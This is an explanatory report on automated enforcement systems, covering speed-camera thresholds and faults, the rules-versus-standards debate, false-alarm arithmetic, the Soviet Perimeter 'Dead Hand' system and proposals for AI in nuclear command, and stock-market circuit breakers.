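# Automated enforcement mechanisms and how the meaning of a violation changes

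## What an automated enforcer is and how its idea of a violation can change

An automated enforcer is a system that imposes a consequence, or starts the process of imposing one, when events meet a condition that someone set in advance, called the trigger. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Stock exchanges also halt trading after a steep enough fall in prices, some contracts are computer programs that move money on their own, and some sanctions come back into force unless a vote stops them. Some systems for nuclear retaliation could act even after an attack has killed the people who would have given the order. All of these apply a rule to events that happen after it was written, sometimes decades later, when prices, weapons or habits have changed. How much of this work a machine can safely do alone depends on the part of the work, so it helps to look at the parts of a simple enforcer separately.

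### The parts of a speed camera

On a British street with a 30 mph limit, the limit is the rule, and a speed camera enforces it through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the violation. The proxy here is the speed reading for one vehicle at one spot, which a sensor produces. The threshold, the value of the proxy at which the trigger counts as met, is higher than the limit. Hatton (2025), in *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences (2025)*, recommends on behalf of Britain's police chiefs that action beyond a warning start at 35 mph. The recommended figures are the limit plus 10 per cent plus 2 mph, so a driver in a 70 mph zone faces action from 79 mph. Only part of that margin allows for error in the instrument. An approved device may read at most 2 mph too high (3 per cent at speeds above 66 mph), so police could enforce the 30 mph limit from 32 mph, and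 the other 3 mph of the margin are a matter of policy.

The response depends on the driver's speed. An eligible driver recorded at between 35 and 42 mph can take a speed awareness course, other drivers receive a fine and three penalty points, and cases from 50 mph go to court. The adjudicator is the person, body or program that decides whether a disputed case is a violation. For the camera, the police force that handles the record decides first, and a court decides if the driver contests the allegation. An override is a power to stop, delay or reverse the automatic response, such as the police's power to drop a batch of cases. A revision is an openly made change to the rule, proxy or threshold. For example, a council can lower the limit to 20 mph, and the police chiefs plan to review their guidance by August 2027.

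One of these parts can fail while the others work, as happened on English motorways. Cameras there enforce variable speed limits, which change with the traffic and are shown on overhead signs. After an upgrade that began in 2019, some cameras lagged slightly behind the signs. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, gives the example of a driver who speeds up from 40 to 50 mph when the sign changes from 40 to 50, but is recorded as speeding because the camera has not yet received the new limit. The fault was in the link that supplied the camera with the current limit, while the rule and the speed measurement were correct. *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, Lightwood's ministerial statement to Parliament in December 2025, put the number of false activations at about 2,650 over four years, out of roughly 6 million.

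A driver's challenge to a speeding charge on the M5 motorway led the government to the fault, so the route of appeal to an adjudicator worked. But the authorities were slow to override the system. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes an independent review which found that National Highways, the state company that runs the roads, first heard of a problem in January 2025. The company stopped sending the camera data to police on 17 October, and the review counted ten missed chances to bring the problem under control before the public announcement in December. The override was also indiscriminate. Police chiefs told the affected forces to cancel cases in progress whether or not the fault had affected them, and more than 36,000 drivers had their courses cancelled. In November 2026, after tests revealed a possible second fault from the same upgrade, the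 Home Office withdrew its approval of the cameras.

### Why hand enforcement to a machine

One reason to automate enforcement is that people can't always handle the number of cases or respond quickly enough. Six million activations in four years come to about 4,000 a day, more than any roadside patrol could handle. In other settings there are few cases but little time to act, since a market can collapse or a missile can arrive before a committee can meet.

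Another reason is impartiality, since a camera gives the same reading for a judge's car and a plumber's van. But equal readings do not always mean equal conduct. Hatton notes that a police officer might send a driver to court for a modest excess near a school at certain times of day, but give only a word of advice for a similar excess on a well-lit road in good weather outside term time. Cameras detect a large majority of speeding offences and take no account of mitigating circumstances, which Hatton accepts can look unfair to drivers. People still exercise judgement earlier in the process, when they decide where to place the cameras and what speed triggers enforcement, and each chief constable remains free to set local policy.

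The third reason for automating enforcement is to make threats and promises believable. People doubt a threat or promise when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. Handing the response to a mechanism leaves its owner no chance to back down. Theorists of commitment developed this idea largely with nuclear deterrence in mind. This reason conflicts with the lesson of the motorway cameras, because an override that lets people correct an enforcer also gives everyone reason to doubt that the response will come.

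### Precise rules, broad standards and unsettled cases

A trigger must exist before the event that sets it off, so its designers have to write a precise rule rather than a broad standard. A rule, such as a 30 mph speed limit, has its content from the start, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with due care, gets much of its content afterwards, when an adjudicator judges what somebody did. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. Rules usually cost more to create because somebody has to settle the details beforehand. Standards cost more to use because each person has to work out what they require before acting, and each adjudicator has to work it out again later. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can find out at low cost how it applies to what they are about to do. A rule therefore tends to be the better choice where the same situation recurs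 thousands of times, as on a road, and a standard where cases are few and unlike one another.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) restates the distinction between when a law's content is decided and how detailed that content is. A rule fixed in advance can be crude or very detailed. Variable motorway limits are a more detailed rule than a constant 70 mph, and they fit the traffic better. But they need a data link, which a constant limit does not, and that link is what failed.

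A rule fixed in advance, however detailed, will catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. A speed camera catches a driver doing 36 mph on an empty street at dawn but not one doing 29 mph past children in fog. British law addresses this by applying both fixed speed limits and general bans on careless and dangerous driving to the same road. Hatton reminds officers that a charge of careless or dangerous driving may suit some cases of speeding better.

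Even precise rules consist of words, and it can be unclear what a word covers. The classic example, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the word alone does not settle whether a bicycle or a pair of roller skates is one. General words have a core of clear applications, surrounded by what Hart called a penumbra, where somebody has to decide whether the word applies. Hart did not think this made law arbitrary, because most applications fall in the core. But applying a rule mechanically in the penumbra produces odd results. Teaching notes from Pomona College describe the critics' example of a fixed test for "vehicle" that lets helicopters and rickshaws into the park but keeps out large battery-powered toy cars.

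Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, challenged Hart's idea that a rule has a core of clear cases. He imagined citizens who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, stresses that the truck is clearly a vehicle in ordinary speech. Fuller claimed that nobody can tell whether the rule covers the truck without asking what the rule is for.

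Much of automation depends on whether Hart or Fuller is right. If Hart is right, a designer can let the machine handle the core cases and send the borderline ones to an adjudicator. If Fuller is right, the machine will sometimes go wrong in cases it classifies as clear, and so won't refer them to anyone. Speed enforcement partly supports both views. The speed reading is nearly all that matters for an ordinary motorist, but an equally clear reading produces the wrong result for an ambulance on an emergency call, which is why Parliament wrote an exemption.

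Computer programs that apply law run into the same boundary. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that people who abuse tax software mostly do it by misdescribing the facts when they sort them into accounting categories, and seldom through the calculation: "the rules compute, and the interpretation at the edges does not". Translating a written rule into a program can also introduce errors. Wiles asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4, since surpassed by newer models, to turn four English rules into code. One rule required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The resulting program measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored height, so it would have treated a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station as zero kilometres away. Three of the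 four programs ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule, and Wiles noticed only while preparing the paper. Four rules and one model are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that a program may enforce the wrong rule without any visible failure to alert its users.

### Revision and drift

When a legislature lowers a speed limit, more drivers become offenders and everyone can find out why. The cases that count as violations can also change without anyone openly changing the rule. This report calls that drift, and it has four main sources.

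The effect of a fixed threshold can change as the world changes. As prices rise, a duty to report every cash payment above $10,000 starts to cover purchases that used to cost too little to report.

The proxy can stop matching what it stood for, often because people adapt to it. For example, if drivers brake for a speed camera and speed up again after passing it, the camera records lawful speeds on a road where people drive too fast.

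The adjudicator's standard can change. A police force with a growing backlog may start to drop marginal cases that it would have pursued a year earlier. Experiments have found similar shifts in people who have no backlog.

Finally, exceptions and clarifications accumulate. Britain's exemption for fire, ambulance and police vehicles now also covers the National Crime Agency. A 2021 court ruling excludes "blood bikes", motorcycles that carry blood for hospitals.

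Drift need not be a defect. Each exception may be sensible and have gone through a public procedure, yet nobody may have considered the resulting rule as a whole. Drift can also be deliberate. On 14 May 2019, London's police lowered their camera threshold from the limit plus 10 per cent plus 3 mph to the limit plus 10 per cent plus 2 mph. In a 20 mph zone, action now began at 24 mph instead of 25. According to The Independent, the force did not announce the change. It was a single decision rather than a gradual slide, but it affected drivers in much the same way, because the signs stayed the same while drivers could now be penalised at speeds that had previously been safe from a penalty. A member of the public who later asked about the change thought it dated from September 2022, and the Metropolitan Police had to correct the date.

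According to the same disclosure, London's cameras led to 366,681 speeding notices in 2021 and 709,305 in 2023, a rise of 93 per cent. The threshold was cut before 2021, so the cut cannot account for the increase. Pandemic restrictions had also kept traffic down for part of 2021. Violations can double because of worse driving, more traffic, more cameras or a different standard, and the total alone is not enough to tell which.

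### What a threshold does when violations are rare

Every enforcer sometimes responds when no violation has occurred, which is a false alarm, and sometimes fails to respond to a violation, which is a miss. How much false alarms matter depends heavily on how rare violations are, and people have poor intuitions about this relationship.

Suppose a system examines 10,000 events, of which 10 are violations. It detects 99 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of innocent events. On average it produces 9.9 correct alarms (10 × 0.99) and 99.9 false ones (9,990 × 0.01). Only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real, even though both error rates are low, because innocent events outnumber violations by 999 to 1. In general, if *p* is the share of events that are violations, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* +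 (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose the designers now require a stronger signal before the alarm sounds, which lowers the detection rate to 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| False alarms | 99.9 | 10.0 |
| Violations missed | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 9% | about 44% |

The stricter setting's alarms are far more trustworthy, but it misses two violators in ten. Compared with the looser setting, it produces about 90 fewer false alarms and 1.9 more misses, or roughly 47 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error. The looser setting is clearly better if a false alarm takes up an hour of an analyst's time and a miss leaves a nuclear test undetected. But if a false alarm leads to a missile launch,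 even the stricter setting is intolerable.

Speed cameras mostly avoid this problem because speeding is common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 events had been violations, 92 per cent of the alarms at the looser threshold would have been real. This helps to explain how the motorway cameras could malfunction for four years while the known fault accounted for fewer than one in a thousand activations. An enforcer designed to detect something that may happen once in a decade lacks this advantage.

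A second check greatly increases the share of alarms that are real. If every alarm from the looser setting goes to another test with the same error rates, about 9.8 real alarms and 1 false one remain, so 91 per cent are real. This assumes that the two tests err independently. A second motorway camera that received the same delayed signal would have produced the same error as the first.

The misses also matter because they are seldom random. They cluster just below the threshold, among the smaller or quieter violations, and people who learn the threshold can stay under it. Choosing a threshold therefore partly decides what the rule forbids in practice. Hatton concedes that the published figures have created a "pseudo speed limit", since many drivers understand that they are unlikely to face action below 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. An ordinary camera case at 33 mph goes no further, though police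 may still prosecute drivers at that speed case by case.

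## Automatic nuclear retaliation: what would set it off

Nuclear retaliation is the hardest threat to make credible, because a government that has already been hit gains little by firing back and may invite a second attack. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can make such a threat without promising to choose disaster, either by raising the risk that disaster happens without anyone choosing it or by giving up the means of avoiding it.

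In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell two of Schelling's illustrations. In the first, two climbers are roped together on a mountain. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can move closer to the edge, raising the risk of a slip, until the other gives in. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In the second, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve. If the other driver sees this happen, he has to swerve himself.

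In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined the extreme case, a doomsday machine. A computer linked to sensors across the United States would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn thought the machine might have most of the qualities strategists want in a deterrent, since it would be frightening, certain to respond and perhaps even cheap. He rejected it because nobody could control it. Any deterrent may fail, and even if this machine never gave a false alarm, a failure to deter would kill everybody, with no chance for a person to step in.

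### When automation pays

For systems that would do less than end the world, the trade-off fits in one line. Suppose automation lowers the yearly probability of an attack by Δ*p*, but adds a yearly probability *q* that the system launches when no attack has happened. If an attack costs *A* and a false launch costs *F*, automation pays only if

Δ*p* × *A* > *q* × *F*

A false launch against a nuclear power would bring retaliation, so the two losses may be about equal. The condition then becomes Δ*p* > *q*. If, for illustration, the yearly risk of a false trigger is 0.1 per cent and the yearly risk of attack without automation is 0.5 per cent, automation has to bring the risk of attack below 0.4 per cent. If the risk of attack without automation is already under 0.1 per cent, no deterrent effect could be large enough to justify the system.

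Small yearly risks also add up. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one false trigger over 40 years is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9 per cent. An owner who switched the system on only a twentieth of the time would cut that to about 0.2 per cent, if false triggers were no more likely in a crisis than at other times. They are probably more likely in a crisis, when communications get overloaded and people expect an attack.

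There is little evidence about the size of Δ*p*. Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments in Britain to study one factor in it, whether people find automated threats more believable. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. In the first study, with 800 members of the public, about half then read that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear launch if NATO did so, and would make the final decision himself. The rest read that a computer would make the final decision. Those who read about the computer put the probability of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying Russia's warning, compared with 11 per cent of the other group.

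This was an easy test because respondents read that a computer would have the last word. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that statement from two later studies, with about 1,060 members of the public and 117 members of Parliament, because a real system might well include an override. Across the three studies they found some advantage for automated threats, but they describe the evidence as somewhat inconsistent. The public respondents, though not the politicians, thought an accidental launch was more likely with automation. Every respondent who read about the automated threat learned that Western intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real adversary might struggle to establish.

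These experiments concern a threat made to support a conquest, where the target doubts that the threatener would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a state might automate launches to make such a threat credible. The Soviet Union instead built its system in case no one was left alive to give the order.

### How Perimeter worked

Early Soviet ballistic missiles stood on duty without their nuclear warheads. According to Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, specialists would have had to fetch the warheads from storage and fit them after an order arrived. By the 1980s missiles could launch within minutes, and the leadership was the weak point. Blair (2014), a former American missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, writes that neither superpower could risk absorbing an attack before retaliating, because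 a first strike could kill the decision makers or cut them off from their forces.

Without a remedy, leaders had two poor choices. They could strike first, or they could launch on warning, which means firing as soon as satellites and radars report incoming missiles. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was the Soviet remedy. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Colonel Valery Yarynich, the communications specialist who took over the troubled project in 1984. David Hoffman, the author of a history of the system, recounts in an obituary that West Hawaii Today (2012) carried how Yarynich cautiously shared details with Blair in the early 1990s and later published a book of his own. The system went on combat duty in 1985. Put together, the accounts of Yarynich, Blair and later analysts give this sequence:

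1. **Activation.** In quiet times the system would usually be off. In a crisis the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, would send a message containing part of the codes that stop lower ranks from launching missiles on their own.
2. **Detection.** Sensors would register the light, radioactivity, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. **Contact.** The system would test its links to the General Staff. If they were working, it would stay dormant.
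4. **Transfer of authority.** If the links were dead, the power to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deeply buried, spherical concrete bunker.
5. **Launch.** The officers would fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. In flight these would send launch orders straight to the nuclear missiles in their silos and on their trucks.

American intelligence watched a test of the last step on 13 November 1984 and at first saw nothing unusual in it. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a mock war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent the launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to them. One of those missiles, whose local crew had no part in the decision, then launched from its silo toward a target area in Kamchatka.

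Bypassing the crews removed a human check that had proved inconvenient. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay by Beudot that draws on Hoffman's book, reports that in earlier exercises many Soviet officers who received a launch order tried to telephone headquarters to verify it. With command rockets, nobody in the missile fields could delay a launch by hesitating, and nobody could recall the rockets after launch.

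### Whether a fully automatic version existed

Accounts disagree most about the officers in the bunker. In Blair's 1993 description, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is automatic. Yarynich thought the officers had a real choice and might refuse to fire because it would achieve nothing with half the world already destroyed. Hoffman was less hopeful because he expected a well-drilled crew to press the button once it had completed its short checklist. Both descriptions fit the same bunker and equipment, so whether the officers serve as an override depends largely on their training and on what they believe at the time.

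Another design would have launched the command rockets without any officers. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarises a 1993 conversation in which Viktor Surikov, who spent decades building and testing Soviet missiles, told an American interviewer that he and his subordinates had designed sensors to do this if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. Surikov's institute director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry both approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a senior commander, rejected it on the advice of a general named Korobushin. Surikov said that the automatic trigger "was never realized".

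The testimony is inconsistent. Hines, who worked from notes, adds that Korobushin himself had revealed the system's existence to him months earlier. Some of the confusion may come from the name. Rijmenants (2010) summarises an interview with Vitalii Kataev, a former party adviser on the defence industry, who used "Dead Hand" for one of two ways of triggering the command rockets. A witness could therefore confirm that the rockets existed while denying that sensors alone could fire them. The Independent's review, *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, reports Hoffman's account that Soviet leaders considered the fully automatic system but dropped it in favour of Perimeter, which had duty officers. This fits what Surikov and Yarynich said and is the most likely version, though it rests on the memories of a few insiders.

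Perimeter's current condition is harder to establish. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still spending heavily to modernise it and keep it on alert. General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that the system existed and was on combat duty. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025. Neither man explained how often the system is switched on, or whether newer software now does any of the officers' work.

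### What could set it off by mistake

Perimeter was meant to answer an American nuclear attack that had killed the country's leaders. No instrument can measure that, so the designers used proxies. They treated an explosion as a sign of an American attack, and lost communication with the leaders as a sign of their death. They treated the leaders' earlier decision to activate the system as consent to a launch in circumstances the leaders had not yet seen.

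*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND study by Barrett, uses a fault tree to examine how these proxies could mislead. A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of events that could produce it. In this tree, a mistaken Dead Hand launch happens only if an operational system exists, Russian leaders perceive a crisis and activate it, the sensors register something like a nuclear explosion near Moscow, communications fail at about the same time, and the operator lets the launch go ahead.

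A meteor could produce the explosion. In October 1990 an asteroid blew up over the central Pacific with the energy of more than a kiloton of TNT. American satellites first registered it as a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took months to work out what it was. According to Barrett, about eight such explosions occur worldwide in an average year. If they are spread evenly over the globe, one occurs within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 2,000 years, so the risk from a meteor is small even before the other conditions are taken into account. Barrett is more worried about a terrorist bomb or an attack by a third country, such as China. The sensors would then correctly detect a real nuclear explosion, and the error would be assuming that only the United States could have caused it.

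Communications can fail because of a cyberattack, an overloaded network or an ordinary technical fault. Requiring lost communications as well as an explosion helps only if the two are independent. Suppose, again for illustration, that each year of activation carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a nuclear-like explosion near Moscow, and that the links are down 1 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide about once in a million years of activation. But a bomb near Moscow may well cut the links itself. In that case the explosion would meet both conditions, and the second would not reduce the 1 in 10,000 chance.

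Barrett describes how this might look from inside the bunker. During a crisis in which Dead Hand is active, terrorists explode one nuclear weapon near Washington and another near Moscow two minutes later. The officer feels the second blast, sees that the sensors have registered it and finds the lines to headquarters dead. He does not know about the Washington explosion. The console shows that every condition for a launch has been met, and he has an hour to decide with no further information.

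The proxies can also miss a real attack. If an enemy killed the leaders with conventional weapons, there would be no nuclear explosion to detect. If the leaders died but the lines to their headquarters kept working, the system would stay dormant.

The circumstances in which these conditions would apply have also changed since 1985. China's nuclear forces are much larger, conventional missiles are more accurate, and hackers can disrupt networks that once failed only through damage or breakdown. A system with the same sensors and checklist would now respond to some events that its designers hardly considered, and might ignore others that they would have wanted it to punish. Secrecy makes this problem worse, because outsiders cannot point out that a condition is out of date.

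The best-known nuclear false alarm involved the Soviet early-warning system, not Perimeter. On 26 September 1983, satellites reported American missiles heading for the Soviet Union after reflected sunlight registered as the flare of a launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the alarm to his superiors as a real attack. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, the number the system had shown. He was relying on his idea of what an attack is for, which did not come from any sensor. The satellite signal met the condition for an alarm, so a machine applying that condition would not have treated the case as borderline and referred it to a person.

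Barrett lists other false alarms with more ordinary causes: a training tape that somebody ran on live American warning computers in 1979, a faulty computer chip in 1980, and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 that resembled a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar. The United States and Russia both try to screen out errors by checking that satellites and radars show the same attack. This check could not screen out the chip's error because the chip was in the communications system, downstream of both kinds of sensor. Because real attacks are so rare, the proportion of alarms that are false is highest here, and so far every alarm has been false.

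The sunlight on clouds that caused Petrov's false alarm in 1983 would not have triggered Perimeter, which waits for the ground to shake from an explosion. Such a system is immune to most early-warning errors, and this is the main argument in Perimeter's favour. Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet leaders preferred to strike first because they did not trust their forces to survive an attack and respond. If Perimeter persuaded those leaders that retaliation was assured, they could wait out an ambiguous warning. Barrett notes that one school of thought, which he traces to Blair, considers Dead Hand less dangerous than launch on warning for this reason.

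The formula then needs another term. Let *r* be the amount by which the system lowers the yearly risk that leaders launch by mistake on a false warning. With equal losses, automation is worthwhile if Δ*p* + *r* > *q*. The extra term helps explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. A secret system cannot deter an enemy, so Δ*p* was close to zero, and Yarynich told Hoffman that the secrecy was utter stupidity. Barrett suggests that the most important audience was the Soviet generals who might otherwise have pressed for an early launch. On that reading, Perimeter's whole benefit was *r*, and it existed only if Soviet leaders would have waited after a warning, which has never been tested.

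### Delegation to American commanders

The United States had the same weakness at the top of its command and dealt with it mainly by giving more people the authority to retaliate. Blair reports that American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are almost the same as Perimeter's. Variants of this advance authority, known as pre-delegation, existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed in 1993 that they were still in effect. Daniel Ellsberg, who had studied pre-delegation as a defence analyst, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine Summary* that he warned the Kennedy White House about it. To his surprise, Kennedy kept it, as did Johnson, Nixon and Carter.

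| | What has to happen | Who decides to fire | What they would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Satellites and radars report incoming missiles | National leaders | Warning data and advice, with minutes to judge |
| American pre-delegation | Contact lost, signs of nuclear explosions at home | Military commanders | Whatever still reaches their headquarters |
| Perimeter with duty officers | Prior activation, nuclear explosion, contact lost | A few officers in a bunker | The console and what they can feel |
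| Surikov's rejected design | Sensors indicate that leaders are dead or cut off | Nobody | Nothing |

Pre-delegation leaves more room for judgement than a bunker console. A commander with a staff and several sources of news might discover that the explosion was a terrorist's bomb, or that the vice-president was alive. Its particular danger is that more people can start a nuclear war, and one of them might do so wrongly or without good cause. Blair adds that, contrary to widespread belief, the military in both countries held all the codes needed for an all-out attack and did not need to get them from the president.

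### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* that the United States should consider a system of its own. They wrote that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president less and less time to respond before a first strike cripples the command system. To keep deterrence credible, they argued, the country might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". In a second article, they argued that the need had grown.

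Senior military figures reacted coolly. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre and strongly favoured using AI elsewhere in the armed forces, said in September 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. Even among analysts who expect AI to help with other nuclear tasks, most do not support using it for the launch decision. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Cox and Williams, who in 2021 welcomed AI for tasks such as verifying arms-control agreements but wanted an accountable human to make the moral judgement behind any nuclear use.

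Some objections to automatic retaliation concern faults that better engineering might reduce, such as software errors and security vulnerabilities, but others would apply even to an excellent system. There is almost no record of real nuclear attacks from which a program could learn to recognize one, so its designers have to supply their own assumptions. The Soviet Union tried this with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mainly evidence that confirmed their fears. VRYAN could not launch weapons, but its output influenced the people who could and contributed to a war scare in late 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

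The proposal also has to be compared with other ways to keep a first strike from stopping the president's orders. Sturdier communications, more dispersed leaders or pre-delegated launch authority would help too, so the benefit of automation is only what it adds to them. Lowther and McGiffin have a stronger argument about time. A shorter warning makes human judgement worse, and a president with five minutes may do little more than approve what a computer recommends. But a machine that decides within those five minutes relies on the same kind of early-warning data that was wrong in 1983, when Soviet satellites falsely detected a missile attack. Perimeter avoided that problem by waiting for a nuclear explosion, but a system that waits that long has much less need for a fast decision.

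### Official positions in 2026

The United States has the most detailed public policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Congress stated as policy in the defence law for fiscal year 2025 that AI must not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires deliberate human action.

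China made its clearest commitment in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, American and Chinese security specialists proposed further safeguards for military AI that build on that commitment, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that AI was also on the agenda when Xi visited the White House that month.

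Russia took no part in the 2024 statement. Under its published deterrence policy, which Putin revised that same month, only the president may decide to use nuclear weapons. The policy does not specify how much of a launch order a machine may carry out. A president who activates Perimeter in a crisis has arguably made the decision in advance.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nonetheless identifies AI in nuclear command as one of the more promising subjects for new agreements, because the United States and China have already made modest progress on it.

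However, "human control" can mean very little. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that early warning, rapid missile retargeting and the rockets that transmit launch codes already rely heavily on automation. A person who bases the final decision on a machine's summary may have less control than the phrase suggests, particularly since people tend to trust computers too readily. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for states to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Perimeter shows why these are needed, because with duty officers in place it would satisfy the 2024 wording even if the human in the loop were a junior officer underground with a dead telephone and a console showing every condition met. A stronger safeguard would have to specify what that officer can learn from sources other than the machine, how long he has to decide, and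 whether his orders allow him to refuse.

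## Stock-market circuit breakers and the resetting of their thresholds

As far as outsiders know, no real event has met Perimeter's conditions for a launch, so nobody can check how well its designers chose them. Stock exchanges have decades of experience with a milder response, the circuit breaker, which stops all trading for a while when share prices fall far enough in one day. American exchanges adopted theirs in 1988 and have reset the threshold three times since, twice because a day's trading had shown that it was set at the wrong level.

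### The American rule

The rule compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, with its value at the previous day's close.

| Fall from previous close | From 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. until the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. After a 7 per cent fall halts trading, the market can reopen and keep falling without another halt until it is down 13 per cent. The exception from 3:25 p.m. protects the normal close, because investors use closing prices to value their holdings and many need to trade at the close to limit their risks.

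The "violation" that triggers a circuit breaker is a dangerous state of the market, since nobody breaks a rule when prices fall. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 22.6 per cent. Sell orders overwhelmed the exchanges and price reports ran late. By the middle of the next day, several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that a planned halt would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". Circuit breakers use a fall in the index as a proxy for that kind of breakdown.

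Detection is almost entirely automatic. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, describes the steps. The company that owns the index publishes its value every second from 9:30 a.m. A data processor compares each value with the day's three trigger levels and sends a message when the index reaches one. The exchanges then stop trading in more than 9,000 securities. Nobody judges whether the market is really in trouble, and nobody can appeal before trading resumes. One step was still manual in March 2020. CME, the Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped its own trading about a minute later.

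The index can lag behind the market it measures. Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, reports that on 9 March 2020 a fund tracking the S&P 500 was already down 7 per cent at about 9:10 a.m., before the official opening. But the index uses a stock's previous closing price until the stock first trades in the regular session, and many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where the opening process is still partly manual, took minutes to open. The index therefore began the day down only 3.6 per cent and did not reach the 7 per cent threshold until 9:34:13. Connault calculates that with up-to-date prices, the index would have triggered the trading halt at 9:30:01.

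### Price bands for single stocks

Exchanges devised a second mechanism, for individual shares, after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Moise and Flaherty (2017) report in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place that afternoon at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

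The limit up-limit down (LULD) mechanism sets a band around a reference price for each stock and blocks trades outside it. The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes, and it changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 per cent. For the largest companies and the most heavily traded funds, the band is 5 per cent either side if the price is above $3. Most other stocks above $3 get 10 per cent, and cheaper stocks get wider bands. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large stock with a reference price of $25, which can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading in the stock then pauses for five minutes unless buyers take those offers or sellers withdraw them before the countdown ends.

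The countdown filters out most brief gaps in supply or demand. In 2025 stocks entered it 97,195 times, and 10,763 of those cases (11 per cent) became pauses. That was about 43 pauses per trading day and 22 per cent more than in 2024. The committee saw no need to change the bands.

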